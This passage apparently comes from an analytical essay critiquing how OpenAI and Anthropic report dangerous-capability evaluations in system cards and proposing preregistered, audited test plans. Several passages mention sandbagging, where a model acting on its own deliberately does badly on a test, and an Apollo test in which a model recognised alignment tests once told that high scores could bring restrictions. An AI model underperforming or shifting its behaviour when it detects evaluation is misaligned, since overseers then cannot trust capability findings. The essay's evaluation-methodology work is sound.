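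The 262 challenges also come from only 19 programs, compiled and protected in different ways. A model that can solve one version of a program may easily solve the others, so the test is weaker evidence of how a model would do on new programs than 262 unrelated challenges would be.

OpenAI tested ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra on the SHP2 protein test and reported the higher score in its table, 0.40 rather than 0.35. Sol scored 0.30. If OpenAI tested only one version of Sol, Astra had an extra chance at a high score. The advantage is small, because averaging Astra's two scores would lower its result by only 0.025. Every score is far below the threshold.

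OpenAI reports biology scores with refusals counted in two ways, but it does not say how many attempts the scores are based on. Readers can sometimes infer a little about this from the decimals. The virology test has 322 questions, each marked right or wrong as a whole. With one attempt per question, 179 correct answers would give 55.59% and 180 would give 55.90%. Astra's published score is 55.78%, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or left some questions out.

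A counting rule can also change which model comes first. OpenAI lowers scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, when a model's answers are long, because long answers have more chances to earn marks. This adjustment changed GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 58.7 to 57.0 and Astra's from 56.9 to 58.3, putting Astra ahead. The adjustment is reasonable, and OpenAI had used it in earlier cards, so it did not invent the rule to help Astra. OpenAI also publishes both scores and the average answer length, so readers can check the effect.

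### The same test name in two cards

Anthropic also used ExploitBench, but scored it differently. It made five attempts at each flaw in two set-ups, or 410 attempts in all. In one set-up, the model worked without interruption, and in the other, the harness prompted it to continue if it stopped before using its 300 turns. Comparing the two shows how many failures come from a model stopping too soon.

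Anthropic's pooled score uses three of the five attempts, chosen at random, while OpenAI's uses all five. If a model reaches a milestone in 30% of attempts, it will reach it at least once in 66% of sets of three attempts and in 83% of sets of five. The two companies' pooled scores are therefore not comparable, even though they have almost the same name. Choosing three attempts at random also adds noise, which Anthropic could have avoided by averaging over all ten possible sets of three, as in the unbiased estimate of pass@k.

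Anthropic also reports the mean number of milestones per attempt. In the uninterrupted set-up, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 out of 16, or 74%. Astra's 100% pools five attempts, so it can't be compared directly with this per-attempt average. Astra may well be ahead, but the gap between the two figures doesn't show by how much.

Anthropic and OpenAI use the same expert results to set different thresholds on SecureBio's virology test. The 36 virologists who took the test scored 22.1% on average. Anthropic considers a model's performance notable if it reaches that average, while OpenAI's threshold is 31%, the level of a stronger expert. The difference no longer matters for the newest models, which exceed both thresholds with scores well over 50%.

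Both cards also include a test called "AAV capsid packaging prediction", developed by Dyno Therapeutics. The model has to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble properly. The rest of the test is quite different:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with known results | 5,000 | None for the test sequences |
| Sequences to predict | 1,100 | 1,000 |
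| Web access | Yes | No |
| Score | Correlation with the measured results | Ability to rank working shells above failed ones |
| Threshold | 0.600 | The score of ESM-2, a free protein model, used in a simple way |

Astra scored 0.528, below OpenAI's threshold, while Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's. OpenAI notes that a simple use of ESM-2 scores 0.288 on its version of the task, so Astra would easily have passed a threshold like Anthropic's. These results therefore do not show that Mythos is better at the task, or even that the companies disagree about how well a dangerous model would do.

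Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 under five conditions, including some in which it could use ESM-2 or train its own protein model. The threshold applies only to the mean score in the condition that allowed neither. Naming one condition prevents the company from choosing the most convenient of the five results, but the threshold then does not apply to the strongest set-up.

### Which snapshot Anthropic tested

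Anthropic usually tests several snapshots of a model during training. It then judges the model's risk from the capabilities of the release candidate, the version it expects to publish, and from the trend across earlier snapshots.

A single snapshot can score low by chance or because late training made it refuse more often, so the trend across snapshots is useful. Suppose four successive snapshots score 60%, 68%, 76% and 73% on a test with a threshold of 75%. The last snapshot, the release candidate, is below the threshold, but the trend suggests that the model may have the capability. Using the highest score would be cautious, but it would also favor scores that were high by chance. Anthropic does not say how it weighs the candidate's score against the trend, and the biology results do not include the series of scores readers would need to do so themselves.

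The card's statements about which snapshots were tested also appear to conflict. In its summary of the risk evaluations, Anthropic writes that "All the evaluations in this section were run on the final snapshot". Two pages later, it says it used several snapshots for the chemical and biological tests, including an earlier helpful-only one. The expert red-teamers generally used that earlier version. Some of the automated tests on known biological weapons also used it, because the ordinary model tended to refuse.

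In the card's introduction, Anthropic says that results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. The later explanation fits this looser rule but contradicts the unqualified statement in the summary. That statement is true of the automated tests on novel weapons, which used the final version. For the tests on known weapons, Anthropic says only that "several" scores come from the earlier snapshot, and it does not identify them in its descriptions of the results.

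This matters little for known weapons, because Anthropic already applies the corresponding safeguards. It matters more for CB-2, Anthropic's higher biology threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it, largely because red-teamers found that the model had few original ideas, made overoptimistic plans and judged technical details badly. The red-teamers mostly used the earlier helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic suspects these weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version.

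A test meant to draw out the model's full ability may therefore have understated it. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence, but says it readily observed similar weaknesses in the final model. That is a fair reason to keep the conclusion. A better check would be to give the same experts both versions without telling them which was which, at least on tasks the final model does not refuse.

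### What it takes to cross a threshold

Gene-synthesis companies screen orders for DNA that could be used to make a dangerous virus. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past this screening and still assemble as intended. It covers ten pathogens and has five criteria for each. To reach the "low concern" level, a model must meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens on at least one method. To reach "high concern", it must do so on every method.

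Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen, so it did not reach even the "low concern" level, which requires success with all ten. A model that succeeded with nine would also fall short. If a model had an independent 90% chance of success with each pathogen, it would succeed with all ten only 35% of the time. The rule therefore measures how reliable a model is across pathogens. This is a poor guide to whether the model could help with an attack, because an attacker needs only one pathogen.

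Lowering the threshold to one pathogen would not fix the test. Anthropic says the automatic grading may reject some valid designs and accept some that would not produce a working virus. Anthropic plans to stop using the test and does not rely on it for its overall conclusion that the model may be able to help someone make a known weapon.

The RNA design test has a clearer rule. A model uses measurements of RNA sequences to predict the scores of others and design new ones. Anthropic compared eight attempts by each model with the results of 57 skilled people. The model's mean score has to exceed the 75th percentile of the human scores to pass one benchmark and the best human score to pass the other.

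Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both prediction and design. One of its eight attempts also beat the best person at prediction, so it would have passed the higher benchmark if Anthropic had counted the best attempt instead of the mean. The mean is reasonable for comparing a typical attempt with a typical person, but the best attempt also matters for the risk if a user could recognise it.

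Anthropic's chart of these results leaves out attempts that scored below the median human. Anthropic discloses this in the caption, but a reader who looks only at the plotted points will think the models perform more consistently than they do.

In another case, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the Tier 2 threshold, Anthropic's higher level of risk for harmful manipulation, in a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic set the result aside as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and because the people the model tried to influence were simulated.

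Both are good reasons to doubt a high score. But the targets were simulated by design, so Anthropic could have decided before the test how much a high score would count. If no score could have led to a Tier 2 rating, the test was useful only for ruling out that rating.

OpenAI, by contrast, counted Astra's passes on two biology tests that it suspected were too easy. This decision was less of a burden because OpenAI already had safeguards for High biological capability. The two cases still show how much a threshold's effect depends on what a company decides after a model crosses it.

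### Scores that change between cards

Anthropic updated its software for the virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. When it retested two older models with the updated software, the one that had scored lower now scored higher.

| Model | Older version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | — | 0.58 |

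If Anthropic had published only Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58, readers would have compared it with Opus 5's earlier 0.59 and seen a small decline. On the updated test, Mythos 5.1 is three points ahead of Opus 5. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and they do not matter for the threshold because every score is more than twice the experts' average. But retesting the older models showed that a lead of three or four points on this test can depend on the software.

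OpenAI changed two of its hacking tests after the GPT-5.6 system card. It revised the ExploitBench scoring to match the public leaderboard more closely and updated the equipment that runs the test. Together, these changes raised scores slightly. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browsers, OpenAI found that the public grading program could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw. It added an AI agent to check the cause of each flaw and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

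Both changes seem to be improvements, and OpenAI disclosed them. But a reader who compares Sol's score from the older card with Astra's from the newer one would be comparing results under different rules. Using only the newer card is safer, but OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A difference between Sol's scores in the two cards could therefore come from the scoring rule, the equipment, the model or luck.

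Anthropic handled a change to the RNA test particularly well. It found that two new measures, the median design score and prediction accuracy on the top 5% of sequences, better distinguished recent models. It reported both but kept applying the thresholds to the original measures to keep the results comparable with earlier cards and with the human scores. Readers get the more informative numbers and have no reason to suspect that the company changed the measure to alter the verdict.

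OpenAI also retired its two older hacking tests because models had become too good at them, and replaced two biology tests that it considered flawed. It says it began work on the biology replacements before it started testing Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra's scores prompted the change. The new biology thresholds are preliminary. OpenAI based the SHP2 threshold on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise its methods.

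Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on measures of how fast the company's research was progressing. It also used CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

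Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have investigated for less time on the same token budget. If so, stopping early partly explains its score, though Anthropic doubts that the effect was large.

Retiring tests that models have passed makes sense, because those tests no longer distinguish one model from another. But if a company keeps replacing passed tests with harder ones, each new system card will show mostly failures, however capable the models become. The number of thresholds crossed can then fall from one card to the next while the danger rises. Readers need a list of the tests a company has retired and the scores that led it to retire them.

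### Corrections after publication

Two days after publishing its system card for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic corrected several figures that had labelled the model as Mythos instead of Fable. The names refer to different safeguards, so the wrong label can mislead readers about what a result means. Anthropic also corrected the reasoning setting at which Fable 5 had done best on a business simulation, from "max" to "high". More reasoning therefore did not always help, and an evaluator who tested only the maximum setting would have missed the model's best score.

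OpenAI removed one comparison chart from the Astra card six days after release, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. Later in September, it updated some of its tests of the model's conduct and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. It kept the earlier results in the main card, which was better than removing them because readers can compare the old and new tests. In both cases, readers can at least see from a dated change log that something changed.

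### A standard for reporting

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed the STREAM reporting standard in 2025 to make such details routine. It covers tests of chemical and biological capability and draws on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Its criteria fall under six headings: the threat a test represents, how the evaluator built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and how the results affected the company's conclusions. A three-page template helps developers provide the information.

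The September cards report human baselines fairly well. OpenAI reports that 19 scientists took its ProtocolQA laboratory test and 12 took TroubleshootingBench. These sample sizes help readers judge the thresholds. If each of the 12 scientists received an overall score, the 80th-percentile threshold would depend mostly on the third- and fourth-best scores, so recruiting one or two different people could have moved it by several points.

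Elicitation is harder to assess. OpenAI says it tried various methods, including different prompts and harnesses "where relevant", but does not say how many it tried on each test, how it chose among them or how much the scores varied. Anthropic gives time and token limits for several of its biology tests, which is more useful, but its descriptions of those tests also omit how many prompts or harnesses it tried first.

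In November, OpenAI began to separate the tests behind its ratings from other results. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections for evaluations used to assess each level of risk, followed by "additional informational assessments". This separation is especially useful because the ratings changed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for its ability to speed up AI research, a level GPT-6 Astra did not reach, while the related GPT-6.2 Sol remained below it.

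The headings show which tests OpenAI considers relevant to a rating, but not when it decided this. A company could move an inconvenient test to the informational section after seeing the score. Readers can check for this by looking in the next card for tests that changed sections without explanation.

### What the companies leave out

System cards can give the least information about attempts for their most important results. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra rests partly on tests its experts ran against real products. OpenAI describes successful attacks on a browser and an operating system and says the targets "included" these two, but it does not report how many other targets there were, if any, or how many attempts Astra made at each target.

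Two successes show that Astra can break into some well-protected software, but OpenAI writes in its summary that the model can do so across "many" such systems. To judge that claim, readers need to know how many systems Astra failed to break into, because two successes on two targets would be much stronger evidence than two on twenty.

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the firm Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none of its successes were against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts, however, describe the operating system that Astra broke into as hardened. Irregular and OpenAI may be using the word differently, or OpenAI may have given Astra a larger budget. OpenAI's experts let the model use up to 64 helper agents and its highest reasoning setting, Ultra.

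OpenAI withholds some details for good reasons. It does not name the products that Astra broke into, or give the exact configurations and attack methods, because some systems may still be vulnerable. It keeps a fuller report on its safeguards private because parts of it could help attackers. It also withholds its detailed biological attack scenarios, although it has shared them with selected outside experts.

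Anthropic withholds many of its measures of how much AI is speeding up its own research, calling them sensitive. It gave METR more information than it gave the public, including scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 and other models. A source that METR could not disclose also strengthened its view of how capable the model might be. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on that point, but this is better than relying on the developer alone.

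These reasons do not justify leaving out the basic counts. OpenAI could report how many products its experts tested Astra on, how many attempts there were at each, and that Astra broke into two, without naming any of them. Anthropic could list the snapshot behind each biology score without describing how to make a weapon. Either company could publish how many prompts and harnesses it tried before choosing one. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these details, though a competitor might learn something about how much effort the company puts into testing.

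## What to fix before testing begins

Readers cannot tell from either of the September system cards whether the company chose its counting rules before or after seeing the scores. A dated plan would show this, and evaluators can now draw on several proposals for writing one.

### Proposals for planning a test

The most detailed is PREP-Eval, in which Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases:

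1. Goals and objectives: evaluators write down why they are running the test, what they will measure and how precise the answer has to be.
2. Design: they choose a method, justify it and specify the analysis.
3. Project plan: they set a timeline, ask others to comment, and lodge the plan in a repository that records the date.
4. Data collection: they try the test on a small scale, fix any problems, record the changes and then run it in full.
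5. Analysis: they carry out the planned calculations, check the assumptions and look into unusual results.
6. Conclusions: they write a report that explains every departure from the plan, and lodge it beside the original.

The first phase separates an evaluation's purpose from what it measures because the purpose affects every later choice. Two teams might both measure how often a model breaks into a network, one to track progress and the other to decide whether to release the model. The team deciding on release also needs a realistic attacker, enough attempts to rule out rare successes, and a rule for what happens if the model succeeds.

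Registration can be public or private. Carro and colleagues expect outside comments at this stage to discourage evaluators from registering tests they have already run, since a reviewer may ask for a change they can no longer make.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with five existing studies and one imaginary one, so there is no evidence yet that teams who follow it from the start report their results more faithfully. They designed it mainly for small and medium-sized teams. They warn that it may be counterproductive for very short timelines or purely exploratory work, and testing before a major release often involves both.

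PREP-Eval also leaves much of the elicitation until after registration. Evaluators would often discover during the small trials in phase 4 that a model needs a different harness, and the protocol requires them only to record the change. In a dangerous-capability test, the search for a better harness can affect the result more than anything else, so the plan has to cover that search too.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for reporting results, based on 52 papers that give advice on AI evaluation. Preregistration of the design is among its first items. But the accompanying website gathers its information from published sources, so the researchers left it to separate registration systems to record commitments made before a run, and a card can only refer to such a plan.

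Their survey of more than 100,000 published results shows that readers can seldom reconstruct all of a test's settings afterwards. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to compare them with. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time.

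OpenAI's playbook starts from the claim and matches the set-up to it:

| Claim | Set-up |
|---|---|
| The model has a capability | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by a stated kind of adversary, within a stated budget |

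Evaluators who state which claim a test is meant to support before they run it will find it harder to present a comparison between models as evidence of safety later. METR, for example, uses a small set of shared harnesses so that readers can compare models, but a low score may mean only that the shared harness suits the model badly. If a score is still rising at the budget limit, OpenAI wants evaluators to describe it as the result for that harness and budget, not as the most the model can do. Most of its playbook is about what to put in the report, however, and it does not call for evaluators to file a plan before testing.

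In 2024, METR published an example of a complete procedure for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks without human help. Evaluators would improve the prompts, harness and training on development tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. If the 95% confidence interval for the score included the threshold, they would either run all the tasks again, with a correction for checking the results more than once, or treat the model as above the threshold. To judge whether the elicitation was adequate, they would ask whether another team could quickly and predictably get a better score.

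METR wanted a small team to be able to finish the procedure in about a month for a few million dollars. The one threshold it was willing to suggest, a score equivalent to an hour of human work, is far below what current models can do. The procedure and METR's warning about changing tests are less outdated. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer will often have a good reason to build a more accurate test, but will also be under pressure to build one that gives the result it wants.

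### What laws and official guides require

None of the main rules for AI developers requires them to lodge a plan for a test before running it, although some come close.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, minimise under-elicitation and match the abilities of likely misusers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that they must bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe or cannot find any after reasonable efforts.

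The Code also requires some decisions in advance. Under its text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, each developer must write a framework that sets out its risk tiers, its criteria for accepting a risk and the safeguards each tier would need. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, and give a date and reason for every change. This covers the threshold and the response, at least in general terms, but not the number of attempts, the counting rule or the exclusions for a particular test. The developer may also have most of the scores already by two weeks before release.

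California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and release reports that summarise their risk assessments and any outside evaluations. The law sets no standard for elicitation, but according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must implement their frameworks as well as publish them. A developer that promised in its framework to lodge its test plans would therefore have a legal reason to do so.

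In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US standards agency NIST announced a draft guide with voluntary advice. According to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, evaluators should first document what they want to measure and how they will use the results, and should avoid claims that go beyond the test.

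The clearest official support for preregistration comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes preregistration as best practice. The Network defines it as reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before starting to set up the model. Evaluators therefore have to design the results table before they have any results.

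The guide also recommends keeping separate tasks for exploring, tuning and final scoring, and recording every setting tried. It defines preregistration in its glossary, but its step-by-step advice does not tell evaluators to file a plan anywhere. It does not cover red-teaming, tests of a model's conduct or tests of AI agents, although the Network says that much of the advice also applies to agents. It therefore leaves out many of the tests that matter most for a risk rating.

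### A plan for one cyber test

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model would be of little use to a criminal group trying to take over a company's network. It could lodge a plan like this one, in which the numbers are invented:

| Item | What the developer fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim | With safeguards off, the model takes over the test networks in fewer than 5% of attempts on average |
| Attacker | A small criminal group with public software and no expert hacker, which gets one try at each company |
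| Snapshot | The helpful-only version of the release candidate. If the developer trains the model further, it repeats the test |
| Harness search | 30 configurations on 12 development networks, including the best public harness. The highest average wins, and the developer logs every result |
| Budget | $8,000 and 100 hours per attempt |
| Attempts | 10 at each of 6 held-out networks |
| Check on the test | A human expert breaks into all 6 networks first, to show that it is possible |
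| Counting rule | An attempt succeeds if the model takes control of the main server by any route that would work on a real network. Doubtful cases count as successes |
| Exclusions | After an outage, resume from a saved copy. If a network is faulty, repair it and repeat all 10 attempts |
| Threshold | No successes in 60 attempts |
| Response | If the model succeeds even once, apply stronger safeguards before release |

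The budget follows METR's 2024 rule of allowing at least twice what the human labour for a task would cost. If a skilled person would take 40 hours at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $4,000, so the model gets at least $8,000.

The developer files this plan before the harness search begins. When the search ends, it adds the winning configuration and files the plan again before testing the model on any of the held-out networks. The first version commits the developer to a serious search, and the second stops it from changing the configuration after seeing the final results. The developer should not simply reuse the prompt that worked best on the last model in either version, because elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, as AISI warns.

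The 5% limit applies only to the average over the six networks. After ten failures on any one of them, the model's true success rate there could still be as high as 26%. The limit is also reassuring only if an attacker has one target. A group that attacked 100 companies once each could expect up to five successes. A developer worried about such a group might want to rule out a success rate of 1% or more, which would take 299 attempts without a success.

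### What 59 failures cost

A model with a 5% success rate has a 5.1% chance of failing 58 times in a row and a 4.8% chance of failing 59 times in a row. An evaluator therefore needs 59 attempts without a success to exclude a 5% success rate at 95% confidence. The plan has 60 because that divides evenly among six networks. The calculation still holds if some networks are easier than others, because unequal success rates make an unbroken run of failures less likely than equal rates with the same average.

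Fifty-nine attempts would cost about $590 on the short tasks for which AISI reported an average cost of about $10. With a budget of $8,000 per attempt, they would cost up to $472,000, and a model that keeps failing will tend to use its whole budget. Testing can also take a long time. Sixty attempts of 100 hours each would take 250 days if run one after another, or just over four days if the developer could run them all at once on separate copies of the networks.

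A threshold of zero successes is also hard on models that deserve to pass. A model with a true success rate of 1% would get through 59 attempts without a success only 55% of the time. The developer can improve its chances by planning more attempts and allowing one or two successes. Every row of this table excludes a 5% success rate at 95% confidence:

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Cost at $8,000 each | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate passes |
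|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | $472,000 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | $744,000 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | $992,000 | 87% |

The developer has to choose a row in advance. If it plans 59 attempts, sees one success and then extends the test to 93, a model with a true success rate of 5% gets two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from about 5% to 7.5%. This is why METR's protocol includes a correction for repeated checks.

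An evaluator who can afford only ten attempts can still lodge a plan, but has to make a much weaker claim.

### An asymmetric rule

If the model takes over one of the development networks during the harness search, it has shown that it can do the task. Ignoring this success would be a mistake, even though the plan counts only the held-out networks and the developer may never use that configuration again.

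Evaluators can handle such cases with an asymmetric rule. A dangerous success found by any means can raise a model's risk rating, but only planned tests with adequate elicitation can support a finding that the model is safe. This is because a success is much stronger evidence that a model can do something than a failure is that it can't.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) support the second half of the rule, arguing that developers should not use a test as evidence of safety unless they state and justify the assumptions behind it. These assumptions include that the testers considered every relevant threat, chose suitable tasks and adequately elicited the model's capabilities. Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, regulators could halt development if tests revealed a danger or if the developer's justifications were inadequate.

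Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people, partly because testers can have better access to the model than attackers do. They see no way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find methods no human tester has thought of or deliberately do badly on the test. In their view, a test like the one in the plan might support a claim about misuse by a criminal group, but no existing test could show that a model acting on its own is harmless.

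The first half of the rule could cause false alarms. Suppose testers make 1,000 exploratory attempts at tasks that the model cannot do, and faults or shortcuts make 0.5% of them look like successes. At least one false success is almost certain. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten false successes would still have a 39% chance of missing at least one. Adding a second, equally good reviewer working independently would reduce the chance that both miss the same one to 5%, although a subtle fault might fool both.

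An apparent success should therefore raise the rating only if it survives a review, although developers may need temporary safeguards in the meantime if the danger is serious. Developers also need a way to lower a wrong rating. Otherwise, staff would have good reason to fight every alarming result, because they could never undo a mistake. A developer can use a new planned test for this, provided that it files the plan first and independent experts review it. This would also address METR's worry about replacement tests designed to give the desired result.

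A more serious objection is that the rule discourages developers from exploring, because what they find can justify raising a model's rating but not lowering it. The second half of the rule corrects this only if a model gets the higher rating by default unless it has been found safe. Under that default, a developer that has not looked hard would have to apply the stronger safeguards anyway, because it could not show that its elicitation was adequate.

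The plan can withhold a finding of safety if the developer does not use the time reserved for open-ended testing. The developer could still assign its least imaginative testers to those hours, so it would be better to give some of the time to outsiders who gain from finding something, such as researchers who can publish what they discover. A developer that does not want to pay for open-ended testing can accept the higher risk rating instead.

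### When methods improve during testing

Suppose the model has failed 30 of its 60 planned attempts when an engineer builds a harness that works much better on the development networks. If the developer keeps to the plan, it will finish a test it now knows is too weak.

Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators can depart from a plan as long as they explain why. In this case, the developer would file a dated amendment that describes the new harness and reports the 30 failures. It would then start 60 new attempts, because the first 30 are evidence only about the weaker configuration. It could reuse the same networks if nobody used the earlier attempts to design the new harness.

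Developers can also use amendments to escape an unwelcome result, as medical researchers often did. An amendment that makes the developer's claim harder to support needs only a date and a reason. But if an amendment makes the model look weaker, such as a smaller budget or a new reason to exclude successes, an outside reviewer should approve it before the developer relies on the new score.

The report can then present planned, amended and exploratory results separately. This lets testers try whatever they like without pretending they planned it, and readers can see which low scores the developer can use as evidence of safety.

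### When the release date is close

Outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks with a new model, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Two such evaluators, AISI and Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Writing a plan might seem to take time away from testing.

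Most of the plan does not depend on the new model. Evaluators can choose the attacker, tasks, counting rule and threshold months earlier, and leave blanks for the snapshot and the winning configuration. They can reuse the plan for the next model and mark what has changed. Carro and colleagues mention that AISI uses preregistration partly to speed up its evaluations.

A plan cannot shorten the harness search. If the search needs three weeks and the evaluator has five days, the evaluator can make only a narrower claim, such as that the model failed in a basic harness. The developer then has to delay the release or accept the higher rating. Lack of time is an equally good reason not to call the model safe with or without a plan.

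### Leaks and secrecy

Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published plan could end up in a later model's training data. That model might learn about the tasks, or that a high score will lead to restrictions.

OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring about its behaviour. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples, which suggests that a model can recognise when its score has consequences.

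Plans can contain other sensitive details, such as how to attack a network or which step in making a weapon is hardest. A developer may also want to hide its best harness from competitors.

Sealing the plan deals with most of these concerns. The developer publishes only a digital fingerprint, a short code that a standard program calculates from the file. Nobody can work out a detailed plan from the code, and changing a single character of the plan would produce a different code. When the developer later publishes the plan, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the plan is the original.

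A fingerprint alone doesn't stop a developer from sealing 20 plans with different counting rules and opening only the one that gives the best result. To prevent this, an outside body should keep a numbered list of all the plans sealed for each model and make the developer account for every one. It should also control when testing can begin, perhaps by withholding the final tasks until the plan arrives.

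Government testers such as AISI could do this, and the EU's AI Office could too. The Office already has rules for handling confidential information developers send it under the Code. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use when outsiders handle secrets, including non-disclosure agreements, encrypted transfers and logs of who opened which files.

Much of the plan can be public from the start. In the cyber example, the developer could publish the number of attempts, the counting rule, the threshold and the response, and seal only the networks and the details of the harness. If the developer never opens the sealed part, as may be necessary for some biological tests, the public has to trust the outside body to confirm that the developer followed it.

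### Who would check

Experience with clinical trials suggests that developers would often depart from their plans without saying so if nobody compared the plans with the reports. Regulators have some power to act. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But a regulator will struggle to penalise a developer for breaking a plan that the law didn't require.

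After release, when there is less time pressure, an auditor could compare the sealed plan with the records of the attempts and the published report. Checking a random sample of tests would usually catch a developer that repeatedly departed from its plans. If auditors examined one test in five, a developer that departed from its plans in ten tests would have an 89% chance of being caught. Auditors would miss a single departure 80% of the time, so they should always check the tests that decide a rating.

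The audit also depends on complete records. A developer could delete an inconvenient run before handing over its logs, and the auditor would find that the remaining runs matched the plan. Independent records of computing use could reveal the missing run. For the most important tests, the outside body could run the final attempts itself.

An auditor who finds an undisclosed departure does not need to prove that the developer meant to mislead. Under the asymmetric rule, the developer would lose its finding of safety and have to apply the stronger safeguards until a new planned test supported a lower rating.
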